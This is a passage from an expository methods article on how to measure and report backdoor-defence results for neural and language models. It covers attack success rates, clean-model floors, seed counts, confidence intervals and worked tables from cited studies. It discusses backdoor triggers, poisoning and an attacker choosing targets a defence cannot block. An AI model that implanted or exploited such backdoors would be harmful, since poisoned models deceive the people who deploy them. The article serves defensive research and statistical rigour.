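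Computing time is a weaker reason for a paper that proposes a single defence. The average run in that study took about an hour and a half, so testing a new defence and six rivals against five attacks, with five seeds each, would take 175 runs, or about 11 days on one machine at the same speed. Large language models need more computing, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues used three seeds even for a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computing than training the whole model. Computing time is a convincing reason when someone has to train a large model from scratch.

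Lack of space can explain why a paper omits standard deviations, but not why it omits the number of runs. The main table of Zhang and colleagues has 144 entries in a paper of about four pages, and adding a standard deviation for each would double the number of entries. A sentence giving the number of runs and the largest standard deviation would take only two lines, and the results of every run can go in an appendix or with the code.

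Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly. This is plausible, but their only evidence is the growing number of papers.

The best scientific argument for single runs is that some effects are too large to be noise. If results have a standard deviation of s between seeds, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than about 2.8s only one time in 20. When s is 5 points, that threshold is about 14 points, so a fall in ASR from 95% to 10% is enough to show that the defence had an effect in that setting, but a 5-point lead over a rival could easily be chance. The argument requires an estimate of s, which has to come from repeated runs somewhere.

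Using few seeds because the effect is large also assumes that results cluster around one value. In the multiplication task of Corallo and colleagues, a single run with 13 as the target would have shown either a backdoor that almost always works or no backdoor at all. Although the effect is nearly as large as possible, one run would have had about a 40% chance of missing it. Large effects are a good reason for few repeats when the attack implants the backdoor every time and the defence either always works or always fails. Weak attacks, low poisoning rates and defences that first have to find the trigger don't meet that condition.

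## Writing up the result, and judging someone else's

A results section for the invented data needs one paragraph and one small table. The clean accuracies, also invented, are the share of 1,000 ordinary questions that each victim answered correctly before and after the defence.

> Over five installations, the defence lowered the mean ASR from 45.8% to 11.6%, a drop of 34.2 percentage points (95% t-interval over installations: 10.8 to 57.6). The clean twins refused 6.4% of the same triggered prompts. Floor-corrected mitigation, computed as a ratio of means, was 86.8% (95% Fieller interval: 78% to 129%). The backdoor barely took hold in seed 3, where the victim refused 9% of triggered prompts and its twin refused 7%. Without seed 3, mitigation was 85.6% (76% to 109%). Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points, from 71.0% to 69.9% (95% t-interval for the loss: 0.7 to 1.5). Any refusal counted as a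 successful attack, and each ASR comes from 200 prompts.

| Invented data | P (%) | D (%) | C (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 62 | 14 | 6 | 48 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| Seed 2 | 48 | 10 | 8 | 38 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Seed 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| Seed 4 | 71 | 20 | 5 | 51 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Seed 5 | 39 | 9 | 6 | 30 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
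| Mean | 45.8 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 34.2 | 71.0 | 69.9 |

The reasons for these choices are short:

- With P, D and C for every seed, readers can compute any other score.
- The drop comes first because it involves no division.
- The ratio of means avoids the mean of ratios, which seed 3 pulls up to 109.8%.
- Fieller's interval allows for the uncertainty in the gap between P and C.
- Seed 3 stays in the main result unless a rule set in advance excludes it, and the second percentage shows how little the estimate depends on it.
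- Clean accuracy shows that the defence did not lower the ASR by ruining the model.

A table comparing several defences needs more columns. Fan and colleagues list each defence's ASR alongside its largest loss of ordinary performance on any dataset, the number of clean examples it needs and the running time it adds. Xu and colleagues report the number of seeds in which the defence removed the backdoor, out of the number attempted.

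### The number after the "±"

Suppose a paper on the same five seeds reported only "mitigation 110%", a "±" sign and a number. Three different numbers would be correct.

| Printed result (invented data) | What the number is | Range it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 110% ± 23 | Standard error | 87% to 133% |
| 110% ± 51 | Standard deviation | 59% to 161% |
| 110% ± 63 | Half of the 95% interval | 47% to 173% |

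A reader who mistakes the 23 for a 95% margin would conclude that the defence removes at least 87% of the backdoor's effect, but the actual interval goes down to 47%. Labelling the 23 prevents this mistake, but seed 3 would still dominate the average, which is the more basic problem.

If a paper labels its ± figure and gives the number of seeds, readers can convert between the standard deviation, the standard error and the confidence interval. For "95% ± 3" from three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends 3 points either side of the mean if ±3 is the interval itself, 7.5 if it is the standard deviation and 12.9 if it is the standard error.

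Fieller's interval doesn't fit the "±" format. For the invented data, it extends 8.5 points below the estimate and 42.1 points above, so a paper should print both limits.

Abad and colleagues also recommend the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results. For the five invented percentages it runs from 85.7% to 95.0%, which leaves out seed 3's 200%. The full range is more useful with so few seeds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the mean of three seeds with the lowest and highest values, so a reader can recover the third value by tripling the mean and subtracting the other two. One cell has a mean of 3.1% and a range from 0.0% to 6.6%, so the remaining seed was at about 2.7%.

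### Wording a wide interval

The interval from 78% to 129% includes 100%, but that doesn't show that the defence removed the backdoor completely. A fair wording would be: "The defence probably removed at least 78% of the backdoor's effect on average, but the data do not show whether any of it remains."

A claim that a defence completely removes a backdoor needs an upper limit on the effect that could remain. In the invented data, D minus C averages 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 13.3. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that an excess of up to 3 points was harmless, these five seeds would not show that the defence met that standard.

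An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a defence is useless either. After the first three invented seeds, the mean drop is 30 points, with an interval from −27 to 87. "The defence had no significant effect" would be misleading, because refusals fell in all three seeds. A better summary would be "The ASR fell by 48, 38 and 4 points in three installations, which are too few to estimate the average drop."

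A mitigation above 100% needs an explanation before anyone calls it over-correction, where the defence pushes the behaviour below its normal rate. *Patronus* (2025), which presents a defence for pre-trained language models, prints no mitigation percentages, but its results table includes the ASR of a clean model. On a set of news articles, the NeuBA attack had an ASR of 34.75% before the defence and 2.18% after it, compared with 5.62% for the clean model. These figures give a floor-corrected mitigation of 112%.

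The gap between P and C is 29 points here, so a tiny denominator is not the explanation. A likely cause is that the defence fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled texts containing the suspected triggers, training that the clean model never had. If so, the defended model has become better than the clean one at handling those triggers. However, the table doesn't show the spread across training runs, so differences between runs could also account for the 3.4 points between D and C.

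### When to leave the percentage out

For the same attack and defence on film reviews, P was 11.15%, D was 8.79% and C was 9.25%. The drop of 2.4 points is a relative reduction of 21% and a floor-corrected mitigation of 124%. The three rates and the drop are enough to report. Neither percentage is worth including, because the backdoor had raised the rate by only about 2 points.

A sensible rule is to leave out the floor-corrected mitigation percentage when the 95% interval for the gap between P and C includes zero, because Fieller's method then cannot give two finite limits around the estimate. With all five invented seeds, the interval runs from 9 to 70 points, so the percentage is acceptable. With only the first three, the interval includes zero, so the paper should report the result only in points.

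A paper also can't report floor-corrected mitigation until someone has measured the floor, unless a clean model would almost never show the target behaviour. If P and D come from different prompts or counting rules, even the drop in points is unreliable, so the paper should print the two rates separately and explain the difference.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Question 7 of the 2026 version asks whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. The guidelines tell authors to name the source of variation, explain the calculation, state its assumptions and say whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. They also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, the ASR of 59.9% ± 48.9 reported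 by Corallo and colleagues would reach 108.8% if drawn as a symmetric bar.

Authors may answer "no" to the question if they give a reason, and the guidelines offer the amount of computing required as an example. Authors therefore have to disclose what they did, but they don't have to repeat runs. They also choose which source of variation to report. An interval over prompts for a single victim would be acceptable if labelled correctly, although it doesn't show how results would vary across other installations.

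In 2021, the checklist only required authors to state whether they had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, calls that "not the worst question in the world" but objects to the longer rules that followed. I think the additions are useful, at least for mitigation percentages. An unlabelled "110% ± 23" would have been enough in 2021, but the current guidelines require authors to say what the "± 23" means.

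ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

### Reading "mitigation 95%, three seeds"

A reader who finds only this phrase in an abstract can check the rest of the paper in the following order:

1. Which formula produced the 95%? If it is a relative reduction, D is one twentieth of P and so at most 5%. If it is floor-corrected, D could be much higher, because the floor could be high.
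2. What was the ASR before the defence? A fall from 100% to 5% and a fall from 20% to 1% are both relative reductions of 95%.
3. How often does a clean model show the target behaviour on the same triggered inputs?
4. What counted as a successful attack, and how many prompts did each model receive?
5. What changed between the three seeds, and did the experimenters leave any runs out? Three runs of the defence on one victim are not three installations.
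6. How much did the seeds differ, and what does any "±" mean?
7. What happened to clean accuracy?
8. Do the tables give the same 95%, and does it cover all the attacks or only the most favourable one? The 76.2% in the abstract by Zhang and colleagues failed this check.

The tables often contain more than the abstract:

| The paper prints | The reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Mean P and D | The drop and the relative reduction |
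| Mean P, D and C | Floor-corrected mitigation |
| Mean and standard deviation over seeds | An interval for the mean, and limits on each seed's result |
| Mean, lowest and highest of three seeds | All three results |
| One run and the number of prompts | An interval for that model only |

If there is no clean twin, the rate without the trigger can roughly indicate the floor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested each language model on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. In one attack on the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT, the target behaviour appeared in 100% of responses with the trigger and 2.5% without it. After the paper's defence, both rates were 3.0%, so the trigger no longer made a measurable difference. In another attack, the rates after the defence were 6.5% with the trigger and 1.0% without it, so some of the backdoor may have survived.

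This substitute leaves out any effect the trigger would have on a clean model, and the poisoning may have changed the victim's ordinary answers.

Even if everything checks out, three successes in three installations, one per seed, are compatible with a defence that fails up to 71% of the time, by the exact binomial interval. The result may still be good evidence that the defence greatly reduced the ASR in those three cases, but it can't show whether the defence beats a rival by a few points, whether a trace of the backdoor remains or whether another attack recipe would defeat it.

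### A published table, step by step

Corallo and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation over five seeds for each attack. The rows below compare their plain network with the rule-bound one on the digit-multiplication task under ReFool, an attack whose trigger looks like a faint reflection in the image. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Attacker's target answer | ASR, plain network (%) | ASR, network with rules (%) | Relative reduction |
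|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7 ± 2.3 | 91.3 ± 1.8 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.4 ± 2.7 | 4.7 ± 1.3 | 94.7% |
| 13 | 89.4 ± 3.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100% |
| 24 | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 8.8 ± 0.5 | 90.2% |
| 81 | 93.4 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.8 | 96.1% |

An abstract could shorten the row for target 1 to "mitigation 95%, five seeds". The 95% is rounded from 94.7%, which is the drop of 84.7 points divided by 89.4. The two networks come from separate training runs, as they would for any defence that acts during training.

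The mean and standard deviation can show whether the backdoor worked in every seed. When a standard deviation divides by the number of seeds, n, as this one appears to, no result can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. With five seeds the limit is two standard deviations, so every plain network had an ASR of at least 84.0% and every network with rules had one of at most 7.3%. The backdoor therefore worked in all five plain networks, and the rules blocked most of its effect every time.

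An interval for the drop normally requires the result of each seed. Without those, a reader can still bound the interval, because the standard deviation of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard deviations. Here the sum is 4.0 points, or about 4.5 after conversion to the usual sample standard deviation. The 95% margin for five seeds is then at most 5.6 points, so the interval lies within 79 to 90 points.

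The table has no clean twin, but it includes FTrojan, an attack that failed on this task. Its "success rate" on the plain network was 19.0% for target 0 and 1.1% for target 1. Of the 100 possible pairs of digit and number, 19 have a product of 0 and one has a product of 1, so these successes look like correct answers. The paper's formula for ASR excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target. But its breakdown for target 0 includes 1,033 inputs that multiply the digit by zero, so the paper probably didn't apply the exclusion.

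For target 1, a floor of 1.1% raises the mitigation only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.9%. Clean accuracy was 98.1% for the plain network and 98.7% for the one with rules, so there is no sign that the rules harmed ordinary performance.

The 95% still doesn't describe the defence as a whole, because the relative reduction for target 0 is only 1.5%. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the attacker only has to make the network misread the digit as 0. Corallo and colleagues calculated the highest ASR the rules allow for each target, which is 100% for 0, about 10% for 1, 24 and 81, and zero for 13. They point out that an attacker who knows the rules can make the same calculation and choose the target accordingly.
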